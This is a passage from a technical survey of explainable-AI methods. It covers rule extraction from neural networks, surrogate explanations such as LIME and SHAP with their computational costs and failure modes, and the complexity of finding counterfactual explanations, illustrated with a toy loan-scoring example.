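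Some of the study's other numbers are less reliable. The team fitted the trees to the same test data they used to measure fidelity, which explains why the ordinary tree scored 100% on every dataset. TREPAN's average rule count rises slowly from 1,505 to 1,530 across eight unrelated datasets, with a standard deviation of about 885 each time. This looks like a running total carried over between runs, so it is not good evidence that TREPAN produces long lists.

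The study also shows that a short list of rules can be useless. On credit data with two classes, a method called RxREN produced only two rules on average, but they agreed with the network in 33% of cases, so reversing their answers would have given higher fidelity.

### Newer methods and larger networks

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) avoids layer-by-layer substitution by working with one chosen layer. For each class, the method selects the neurons whose activation best separates that class from the others and sets a threshold for each neuron. Every input then produces a pattern of neurons above and below their thresholds. The patterns that occur in a class become its rules, and a decision tree shortens them. A final step translates the conditions on neurons into conditions on the input.

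On small networks, NeuroLogic clearly improves on ECLAIRE. For MAGIC, a telescope dataset, NeuroLogic produced 6 rules with 90.8% fidelity in 17 seconds, while ECLAIRE produced 392 rules with 87.4% fidelity in 240 seconds. CGXPlain, another recent method, was slightly more faithful, with 91.5% fidelity and about seven rules, but took 45 seconds. Running times are hard to compare between papers, since ECLAIRE needed only 58 seconds for MAGIC in the 2021 experiments, where it could use six processor threads.

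Geng and colleagues' comparison of rule lengths is misleading. On a breast cancer task, they report an average of 2.7 conditions per rule for NeuroLogic and 27.8 for CGXPlain, but the figures for the older methods appear to be totals for the whole rule set. Their average length for ECLAIRE on MAGIC, 1,513, equals the 396 rules in the 2021 paper multiplied by their average of 3.82 conditions. If so, CGXPlain's 27.8 conditions are spread over 5.2 rules, or about 5.3 per rule, and NeuroLogic's rules are about half as long as CGXPlain's, rather than the tenth that the reported figures imply.

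Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language model far larger than any of the networks in the 2021 experiments, with six layers and 66 million parameters. They used it to sort Twitter posts into four emotions. Rules based on neurons in the last layer were 80.58% accurate, almost the same as the model's 80.59%. Geng and colleagues don't report how often the rules and the model agreed (fidelity), and two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of posts could disagree on up to 38.8% of them.

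Those rules are also not yet readable, because their conditions are about neurons. To translate them into words, the team hid individual words and checked which rules stopped applying. For sadness, this produced sensible keywords such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". Classifying posts by the top ten keywords gave an F1 score of 0.499, where 1 would mean finding every sad post with no false alarms. An existing dictionary of emotional words scored 0.297, but the keywords still miss much of what the neurons detect.

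Trieu and Son's xDNN(ASP) limits the growth of rules by skipping the substitution. It writes the network as a logic program that keeps conditions on hidden neurons as intermediate steps. In the earlier example, the three conditions with four rules each would need 13 rules (12 plus the original one) instead of 64. However, a reader has to follow a chain of rules about neurons to get from the input to the decision.

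Its tests covered only two synthetic datasets and networks with one hidden layer of up to 128 neurons. On XOR, the best program was 94% accurate and the network 96.3%. On the version with three relevant features, the figures were 83.4% and 91.9%. Trieu and Son use "fidelity" to mean how close these accuracies are, so their results too don't show how often the rules and the network agree.

The program grows in proportion to the network and may be hard to inspect by eye, but the researchers found it useful for analysis. It showed that only a few hidden neurons had much influence, so they trained a new network with 10 neurons instead of 128, and it was just as accurate.

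### When the rules are exact but too long to read

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) shows that even a tiny network can produce an enormous list of rules. The method reproduces a network's decisions exactly if every feature is categorical. It is designed for ReLU neurons, the most common kind, which output a weighted sum of their inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. It works out which combinations of categories activate each neuron, then combines the results layer by layer.

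A network with hidden layers of six and three neurons was trained to predict high incomes from the Adult census data. The exact list of rules for its "high income" answer had 12,802 rules. The training data contained only 1,793 different high-income cases, so a list of those cases would have been about one-seventh as long, although it would not cover new cases.

Some of this length comes from the method, not the network. NN2Rules always considers the features in the same order, which speeds up the combining step. But a rule that depends only on the third feature must also specify the first two. If each of those has three categories, the method produces nine rules instead of one.

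Shortening the list can lower fidelity on the cases that the network gets wrong, even when average fidelity stays high. On Adult, keeping only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example gave 99.2% fidelity on test data. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, the same kind of selection gave 98.5% fidelity overall but only 53.1% on the cases that the network got wrong. A simplified TREPAN reached 87.5% on those cases. The network made few errors, so the last two percentages are rough, but they matter to anyone using the rules to find out why the network fails.

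Even a few hundred rules are a lot to read. ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules for MiniBooNE have nearly six conditions each, and at ten seconds per rule they would take more than four hours to read. Several rules can also apply to the same input, and ECLAIRE then takes a majority vote, so one matching rule is not enough to explain a decision. Using only some of the hidden layers halved the number of rules with little loss of fidelity, but more than 700 remained. Random forests have a similar problem, because each tree is readable but the whole forest contains far too many rules to read.

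There is no fixed length at which a list becomes unreadable. Kopanja and colleagues note that some users accept lists that others find too long.

### Rules for a single decision

Explaining a single decision doesn't require the full list of rules. Anchors, a method from the inventors of LIME, searches for a short rule that applies to the input. As long as that rule holds, the model's answer almost always stays the same when other features change.

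The refused loan applicant from earlier has an income of £30,000 and two debts. The condition "income under 40" is not enough, because the lender would accept an applicant with the same income and no debts. Adding "one or more debts" gives the earlier rule, which has no exceptions.

Anchors tests candidate rules on altered inputs, so each new explanation requires more model calls. Because it samples these inputs randomly, reruns can return different rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that local rules also give no information about the model's overall patterns.

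### Checking whether a rule really holds

Anyone can verify the rule for the loan formula with one short calculation, but the same check can be extremely hard for a neural network. Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU neurons and for networks that use only zeros and ones. A single counterexample disproves a rule and is quick to verify, but no known method can confirm every correct rule in polynomial time. Finding one would settle the open problem of P versus NP.

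The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and for any given combination of active and inactive neurons, the network is linear and easy to check. But the MAGIC network in the 2021 experiments had 112 hidden neurons, which allows up to 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³.

Wurm showed that a fast, general way to check rules is unlikely to exist by translating a standard hard problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula. The network's output reaches 1 only if such a choice exists, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast way to check rules would therefore also solve the hard problem quickly.

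This result applies to the worst case. Lal and Mithal's network has nine hidden neurons and at most 512 combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Some much larger networks may also be easy, because most of their combinations never occur.

Wurm also showed that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey all the rules in a set, or whether the rules fix the output for every input. No finite set of the usual kinds of rules can completely determine a ReLU network unless its output is constant, because such rules only specify which outputs are allowed in which regions. Wherever the output varies, slightly rearranging its values within a small region gives a different network that obeys the same rules. NN2Rules can still produce exact lists because they reproduce only the final yes-or-no decision, for a finite number of possible inputs.

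In practice, developers estimate fidelity from a sample. If a rule set agrees with the network on all 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs from the same source. A random sample contains few unusual inputs, so an auditor worried about applicants with ten debts would have to test those separately.

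## What does it cost to explain a model with a simpler surrogate?

An analyst can fit one surrogate to a whole model, as when a decision tree imitates a network's answers, or fit a new one around each prediction. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. A surrogate that covers fewer inputs can be more faithful without becoming more complicated. Local surrogates such as LIME and KernelSHAP can therefore explain predictions from models too complex to summarize briefly as a whole, but the analyst has to fit a new surrogate for every input.

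### How LIME builds an explanation

Take a classifier that sorts messages by topic. LIME explains one of its predictions as follows:

1. Split the message into pieces that a person would recognise, such as words. Each word is either present or absent.
2. Make copies of the message with random words removed.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original message and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
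5. Select at most *K* words with Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and fit the weights of those words by least squares.

The surrogate *g* therefore minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²,

where *f* is the model, *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ records which words the copy kept, and π(*z*) is the weight from step 4.

The analyst has to choose σ, which can greatly change how much a copy counts. Compared with a weight of 1 for the original, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.02 if σ is 0.5, but 0.78 if σ is 2. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists known problems with LIME's locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency.

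Even a rough surrogate can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that was 94% accurate at separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its prediction for one post relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Most of the computation happens in step 3. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

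### What KernelSHAP changes

KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear model to altered copies, but it chooses the weights so that the result is a set of Shapley values. With *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. So φᵢ is the average change in output when feature *i* is added to the known features, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added.

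The order doesn't affect the toy loan score, which is a plain sum, but it does affect the yes-or-no decision. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and has two debts. A typical applicant, whom the lender approves, earns £50,000 and has one. Giving the typical applicant either the refused applicant's income or their number of debts is enough to cause a refusal. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, income contributes −1 when it is substituted first and 0 when it is substituted second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.5. The Shapley value for debts is also −0.5.

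Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear regression gives the same values if each copy has the weight

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [*C*(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)],

where *k* is the number of features that the copy keeps from the original input and *C*(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies that keep all the features or none. This forces the attributions to add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a property known as completeness.

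LIME gives less weight to altered copies of the input the further they are from the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives copies with nearly all features replaced as much weight as copies with almost none replaced. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) showed that the choice of weighting significantly changes how much credit each feature gets for non-linear effects. Two analysts who use different weightings can therefore get different attributions for the same model and applicant, even without sampling error.

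### Counting the model calls

For the fraud system described earlier, explaining each of the 4.2 million daily transactions with 1,000 altered copies would take 4.2 billion model calls a day, or about 48,600 a second. Explaining only one transaction in a thousand would still double the number of model calls the bank has to run.

A thousand copies is realistic. In *FastSHAP* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues measured how many model evaluations different methods needed to reach a fixed accuracy on three datasets with 12 to 96 features. KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000. Pairing each random subset with its complement reduced this to between 250 and 1,000, and the best method, which samples orderings of the features in matched pairs, needed between 200 and 500. A bank could therefore reduce its evaluations severalfold by changing only how it samples.

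Those counts assume that each evaluation takes one call. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so KernelSHAP usually fills them in with values from a background dataset and averages the results. With 100 background rows, 1,000 subsets take 100,000 calls. Jethani and colleagues avoided this by training another network to imitate the model when features are missing, which requires extra training and adds a further approximation.

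Exact calculation by brute force is out of the question. The bank's 87 features have 2⁸⁷ subsets, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶.

### The shortcut for trees

TreeSHAP avoids the sampling by using the structure of decision trees. An input follows one path through a tree if all its features are known, but may follow several if some are missing. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that moves down each tree once and tracks what share of all feature subsets reaches each leaf. It counts subsets of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula weights them differently. The results for separate trees can be added because the Shapley values for a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values.

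For *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, the work grows as *T* × *L* × *D*². An ensemble of 250 trees of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves per tree, so each explanation takes at most about

250 × 64 × 6² = 576,000 steps.

These steps are small arithmetic operations rather than model calls. One prediction from the same ensemble takes up to 250 × 6 = 1,500 comparisons, so predictions for 1,000 altered copies take up to 1.5 million. By this rough count, TreeSHAP saves less than two-thirds of the work compared with the form of sampling that needs the least computation. It saves much more compared with KernelSHAP with 100 background rows, which would need up to 150 million comparisons. TreeSHAP's answer also has no sampling error.

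Later versions are faster still. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the growth to *T* × *L* × *D*, or 96,000 steps in this example. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports speedups of 1.06 to 10.59 times over TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models, with a median of 3.84.

### When exact Shapley values are out of reach

Whether a similar shortcut exists for another model depends partly on which of three common definitions of "known" *v*(*S*) uses. Baseline SHAP replaces the missing features' values with those of one reference case. Interventional SHAP replaces them with values drawn from a population, ignoring any link to the known features. Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that share the known features' values.

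Suppose half of all applicants earn £60,000 and live in postcode A, and the other half earn £20,000 and live in postcode B. A lender's score is 0.05 × income in thousands of pounds and ignores the postcode. An applicant from B scores 1, against an average of 2. Interventional SHAP gives income −1 and the postcode 0. Conditional SHAP gives each −0.5, because the postcode alone predicts the income. An auditor looking for discrimination by postcode would need to know which version produced the numbers.

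Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out how hard each definition of the Shapley value is to compute. "Hard" means that no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time.

| Model | Baseline or interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if features are independent, otherwise hard in general |
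| Tree ensembles that classify by vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

The difference between the two kinds of ensemble comes from how they combine their trees' outputs. When an ensemble adds the outputs, an analyst can explain each tree separately. This doesn't work for a vote, because the result depends on whether the total crosses a threshold. An analyst may therefore be able to explain a fraud score exactly, but not the decision to block a payment.

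A small change to a model can also make its explanations hard to compute. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. For a weighted sum, this only requires inserting the average of each feature. Logistic regression passes that sum through a curve to produce a probability, which makes the average hard to compute, even though people generally regard it as one of the most readable models.

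The difficulty of computing exact Shapley values for a neural network depends on more than the network's size. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies networks whose weights and activations take only two values. For these networks, the computation takes polynomial time when the width of the layers is fixed, but remains hard when only the number of layers is fixed.

These are all worst-case results, and they don't rule out a good approximation. Another option is to fit a surrogate whose structure makes it easy to calculate Shapley values exactly. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) does this in milliseconds, between 25 and 1,000 times faster than sampling. The values are exact only for the surrogate, so any error in the surrogate carries over to the explanation.

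### Training a network to explain

FastSHAP, the method that Jethani and colleagues introduced, trains an amortised explainer to produce Shapley values. It would be very expensive to calculate correct Shapley values for thousands of training examples, so the training does without them. At each step, it picks a random input and a random subset *S* of the features, and penalises the explainer by

[*v*(*S*) − *v*(∅) − (sum of the attributions for the features in *S*)]²,

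where *v*(∅) is the output when no features are known. This is the error that KernelSHAP minimises for a single input, averaged over many inputs. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data would end up producing exact Shapley values.

The table shows times for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. DeepSHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks, and GradCAM produces heat maps from the network's gradients. The last column gives FastSHAP's break-even point against each of the other methods.

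| Method | Training, minutes | Explaining 1,000 images, minutes | Images before FastSHAP saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 694 | 0.04 | |
| KernelSHAP | none | 454 | about 1,500 |
| DeepSHAP | none | 5.39 | about 130,000 |
| GradCAM | none | 0.38 | about 2 million |

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, training FastSHAP took 146 minutes and KernelSHAP needed 1,090 minutes per thousand images, so FastSHAP would save time after about 135 images.

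*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents ShapPFN, a predictive model with a built-in explainer. It outputs one contribution per feature and adds them up to make its prediction. Explaining 50 cases took ShapPFN 0.06 seconds on average across 14 datasets, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Two slow datasets raised KernelSHAP's average considerably, and its median was about 114 seconds. ShapPFN predicted as well as the same kind of model without explanations, but somewhat worse than the leading model of its type. It also explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its existing model to use it.

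Sena and Azevedo also trained a version without the penalty that pushes the contributions towards Shapley values. Its contributions still added up exactly to each prediction, but their agreement with KernelSHAP fell from an R² of 0.96 to 0.18 (1 is perfect). A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual contributions are correct.

Amortised explainers do less well on text. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), their attributions correlated at 0.61 with reference scores for restaurant and business reviews, and at 0.42 for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The reference scores were approximations, because computing exact ones wasn't feasible.

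Training can use noisy estimates that take little compute, but *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) warns that this may fail if the estimates are too noisy, and that the compute needed for a given accuracy is hard to predict. Most explainers also need every input to have the same layout. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for models of physical systems, such as airflow measured by sensors whose positions vary.

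### Same predictions, different reasons

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can reach the model's answers for different reasons. Suppose that in the toy lender's records, everyone with no debts earns £60,000, everyone with one debt earns £40,000 and everyone with two earns £20,000. These two surrogates then reproduce the lender's score perfectly for every applicant on record:

- score = 1.8 − 1.8 × debts
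- score = 0.09 × income − 3.6

The debt surrogate implies that only debts matter, and the income surrogate implies that only income does. For a new applicant who earns £60,000 and has two debts, the debt surrogate gives −1.8 and the income surrogate gives 1.8, while the lender's formula gives 0.2. A single model call for this applicant would reveal the problem, which more records of the same kind would never do.

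A surrogate's fidelity score also depends on the test inputs, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) shows. In one of its experiments, most of the sampled inputs lay far from the case to be explained, where the surrogate happened to fit better. The paper recommends comparing a surrogate with a simple reference predictor. If a lender refuses 95% of applicants, a surrogate that always answers "refuse" has 95% fidelity but doesn't explain why any applicant was refused.

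A surrogate's fit score can stay steady while its explanation changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared thousands of SHAP and LIME explanations before and after grouping numerical features into ranges. LIME's attributions changed, but its local R² stayed almost constant.

### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining neural networks return plausible results even when the network's weights are random. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond.

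The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of surrogate they allow, and how they measure error. The task is identifiable if only one of the allowed surrogates has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method found.

In the lender example, the task is not identifiable if the only questions concern past applicants and any linear formula is allowed, because infinitely many formulas fit perfectly. Adding one question about an applicant who breaks the pattern leaves only the lender's own formula. Better error bars could not have singled it out, because all of those formulas have zero error.

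The paper also recommends a null test. One runs the same method on *B* randomised networks and counts how many of them score at least as well as the real one. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test is practical because it needs only a sample of cases. Testing 500 explanations of 1,000 calls each against 20 random networks takes 10 million calls, about 0.2% of the calls the bank would need to explain one day's transactions.

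The paper's experiments used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with positive reviews. In a test on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

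A third test, on another language model, Pythia, had a positive result. Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Much of this information was already in the model's initial representation of the words, but its later layers added a small, statistically clear improvement over random layers.

These experiments don't show how often LIME or SHAP would fail the same test. As the paper acknowledges, passing it shows only that an explanation reflects something the network learned, and other explanations might fit equally well.

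### Why attributions can mislead an applicant

Inferring from a negative attribution for income that a higher income would help, as people often do, can be no better than guessing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that satisfy completeness and treat features separately when the model does. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

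Two models that use only income could both give a score of −1 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 1 to a typical applicant who earns £50,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −1 − 1 = −2 in both models. In the first model, the score rises steadily between the two incomes. In the second, it falls until £35,000 and then rises. A £3,000 raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, even though the attribution is the same.

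The theorem shows that one can always build such a pair if the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are. If a test based on attributions always catches at least 80% of the cases in which a raise would hurt, whatever the model, then for some models in which a raise would help, it must give a false alarm at least 80% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the attribution and flagging 80% of cases at random.

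This is a worst case, and real models might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

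The result does not invalidate Shapley values as a way of dividing credit, and attributions remain reliable for linear models. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. To find the correct answers in their experiments, they ran each network on 20 copies of an input that differed only in the feature of interest. Doing this for all 87 features of a bank transaction would take 1,740 model calls, about as many as KernelSHAP needs.

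## How hard is it to find a useful counterfactual?

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that reverses a model's decision. Querying the model about one feature can show whether a raise would help an applicant, but not how large it must be or whether clearing a debt would be easier. Finding some change that reverses the decision is often easy, but finding the smallest one, or one the applicant can make, is much harder.

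### The standard objective

Wachter and colleagues search for a new input *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f* is the model, *x* is the original input, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* is a distance. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. They solve this, increase λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to the target.

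The toy loan example shows why λ has to grow. The refused applicant earns £30,000, has two debts and scores −1.3. The target score is 0. Suppose only income can change, and a raise of £20,000 counts as a distance of 1. A raise of distance *u* gives a score of *u* − 1.3, so the objective is λ(*u* − 1.3)² + *u*, which is smallest at *u* = 1.3 − 1/(2λ).

With λ = 1, the answer is an income of £46,000, which scores −0.5, so the lender would still refuse. The answer rises to £55,000 with λ = 10 and £55,900 with λ = 100. It approaches £56,000 but never reaches it, so in practice one aims slightly above the threshold.

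### How the distance decides the answer

To compare pounds with debts, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much the feature varies in the population. Suppose the MAD of debts is 1. The table shows the distance of three successful changes for populations in which the MAD of income is £8,000, £12,000 or £20,000.

| Change | £8,000 | £12,000 | £20,000 |
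|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income to £56,000 | 3.25 | 2.17 | **1.30** |
| Raise income to £40,000 and clear one debt | 2.25 | **1.83** | 1.50 |
| Clear both debts | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The closest counterfactual differs between populations, even when the model and the applicant are the same. Where incomes vary widely, a large raise counts as a small change. But the spread of other people's incomes is weak evidence of whether this applicant can get a raise.

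Wachter and colleagues saw a similar effect with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, the search tended to change earlier grades, because their numerical range is small. For a student with a grade average of 3.7, it returned −1.6, which is impossible. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

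The search also returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data codes as 0 or 1, so the researchers ran it once for each permitted value and kept the result closer to the student's original data. For both Black students in their examples, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that the predictions were independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the prediction.

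### Ways to search

Gradient descent follows the model's slopes towards a lower value of the objective, so it needs a model with useful slopes and usually access to the model's internals. It can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. This makes a good answer more likely but does not guarantee the closest counterfactual.

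The closest counterfactual may also be one that the applicant cannot use. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises

average penalty for the wrong decision + 0.5 × average distance − diversity.

For two counterfactuals a distance *D* apart, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if *D* is 1 and 0.94 if *D* is 3, so moving them further apart soon adds little. The penalty also drops to zero once the decision has safely changed, because otherwise the search would keep enlarging the change to make the model more certain.

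Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals on four datasets were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Versions without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures, but their counterfactuals were closer to the original. DiCE takes up to 5,000 gradient steps from random starting points and is not guaranteed to find the best set. The original version needs the model's gradients, but later versions need only its predictions.

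A simpler strategy is to search past applicants whom the model would approve and return the nearest. This needs stored data and the model's decisions on it, but no gradients. The result is always valid and describes a real combination of features, but it is only the closest among the stored cases. If the nearest approved applicant earns £62,000 and has two debts, but £56,000 would be enough, the refused applicant would aim for £6,000 more than necessary. For forests of decision trees, *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) extends the search from the stored points to the regions that contain training data.

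Ordinary gradient descent does not work on tree ensembles because their output is flat between thresholds. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes a shortcut of finding a counterfactual for one tree, then checking whether it also changes the ensemble's decision. This can fail because a change that makes one tree's output favorable to the applicant may make other trees' outputs unfavorable.

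Mixed-integer programming considers all the trees together. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used it to build OCEAN. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every leaf, and its constraints require that

- the counterfactual reaches exactly one leaf in each tree,
- those leaves agree about the features, so that one tree cannot place income below £40,000 while another places it above £50,000, and
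- the trees' combined output gives the desired decision.

A solver then minimises the distance. It discards whole groups of combinations once it can prove that none beats the best answer so far. This guarantees the closest counterfactual under the chosen distance, but requires access to every threshold and leaf value in the model.

In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) compared OCEAN with their own solver, CPCF, on ensembles of 100 trees up to five levels deep. CPCF treats each numerical feature as a list of intervals between thresholds. This loses nothing, since changing an income within an interval doesn't change the ensemble's prediction. For more than 99% of requests, both solvers found a counterfactual and proved it was the closest within the 15-minute limit. On forests that average their trees' scores, CPCF's median time ranged from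 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across ten datasets, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. A third kind of solver was usually fastest on forests in which each tree votes for a single class.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues note that faster heuristics have suggested changes more than ten times larger than the smallest one needed. At ten times, the toy applicant would be told to earn £260,000 more instead of £26,000.

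Much of an exact search can also be done in advance. A tree ensemble divides all possible inputs into boxes and makes the same decision everywhere within a box. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) finds and indexes these boxes once. For each request, it locates the nearest box with the desired decision and moves the input to the edge of that box. With 100 trees of depth five, each request took between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds, and the answers were still provably the closest. The heavy computation happens during preparation instead, and in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with tree depth.

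### The worst case, by type of model

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known proofs in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. "Hard" again means that no known polynomial-time algorithm solves every case.

| Model | Closest counterfactual | Closest plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time | No result |
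| Weighted sum with a threshold | Polynomial time | Hard |
| ReLU neural network | Hard | Hard |
| Ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | Hard | No result |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, yes-or-no features | Hard | No result |

A single tree is easy to search because one can work out the smallest change needed to reach each approving leaf and choose the smallest of these. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰ ways to take one leaf from each tree, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Most are contradictory, but no known method can sort through them quickly in every case.

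*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that it is hard to find the smallest input change that flips a neural network's output. The proof translates a graph problem already known to be hard into this one. In an equivalent example, a museum wants to place as few guards as possible at its corridor junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. A network can take one yes-or-no input for each junction, indicating whether a guard is there, and output 1 only if every corridor is guarded. Starting from a museum with no guards, the smallest change that flips the output adds the smallest sufficient set of guards.

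The results for plausible counterfactuals assume that a ReLU network determines which inputs are plausible. Even the toy lender's formula could then become hard to explain, because a counterfactual has to satisfy the network as well as the formula. A simpler plausibility test might not have this effect.

Approximating the best counterfactual is also hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. The proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with binary inputs.

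These proofs concern the worst case, so they do not contradict the solvers' results. They also leave continuous features, such as income, largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues recommend more study of average cases and suggest that a reasonable counterfactual is often a better goal than the closest one.

### The price of a realistic answer

The closest counterfactual may combine features in a way that rarely occurs. To prevent this, OCEAN and CPCF can include an isolation forest, a set of random trees that detects outliers by how quickly they separate a point from the rest of the data. The solver then has to find an input that changes the decision without looking like an outlier. Khouna, Emine and colleagues measured the extra time on ten datasets, including these three:

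| Dataset | Plausible without the constraint | CPCF, seconds without / with | OCEAN, seconds without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 96% | 4.6 / 10.9 | 10.3 / 27.0 |
| Spambase (email) | 50% | 11.6 / 43.4 | 61.9 / 106.7 |
| Seeds (wheat) | 18% | 1.6 / 18.5 | 20.2 / 78.5 |

The constraint increased CPCF's median time by a factor of 2.4 to 11.4 across all ten datasets. On Seeds, more than 80% of the closest counterfactuals were outliers, so the constraint was important there.

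Sparsity, or changing few features, is hard to optimise with gradient descent because the number of changed features moves in whole steps, leaving no slope to follow. DiCE therefore leaves sparsity out of its objective. After the search, it resets features with small changes to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the new decision holds. An exact solver can minimise the number of changes directly. For the toy applicant, a limit of one changed feature would rule out the option of earning £40,000 and clearing one debt, which may well be the easiest of the three.

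Most searches can easily include limits on what a person can do, such as a fixed age or a capped income. These limits often reduce the number of possibilities to check, but the search then usually returns a larger change or no answer at all. If the toy applicant can earn at most £50,000 and cannot clear any debts, their best possible score is −0.3 and they have no recourse. An exact solver can prove this, but a gradient search cannot, because it may find nothing even when recourse exists.

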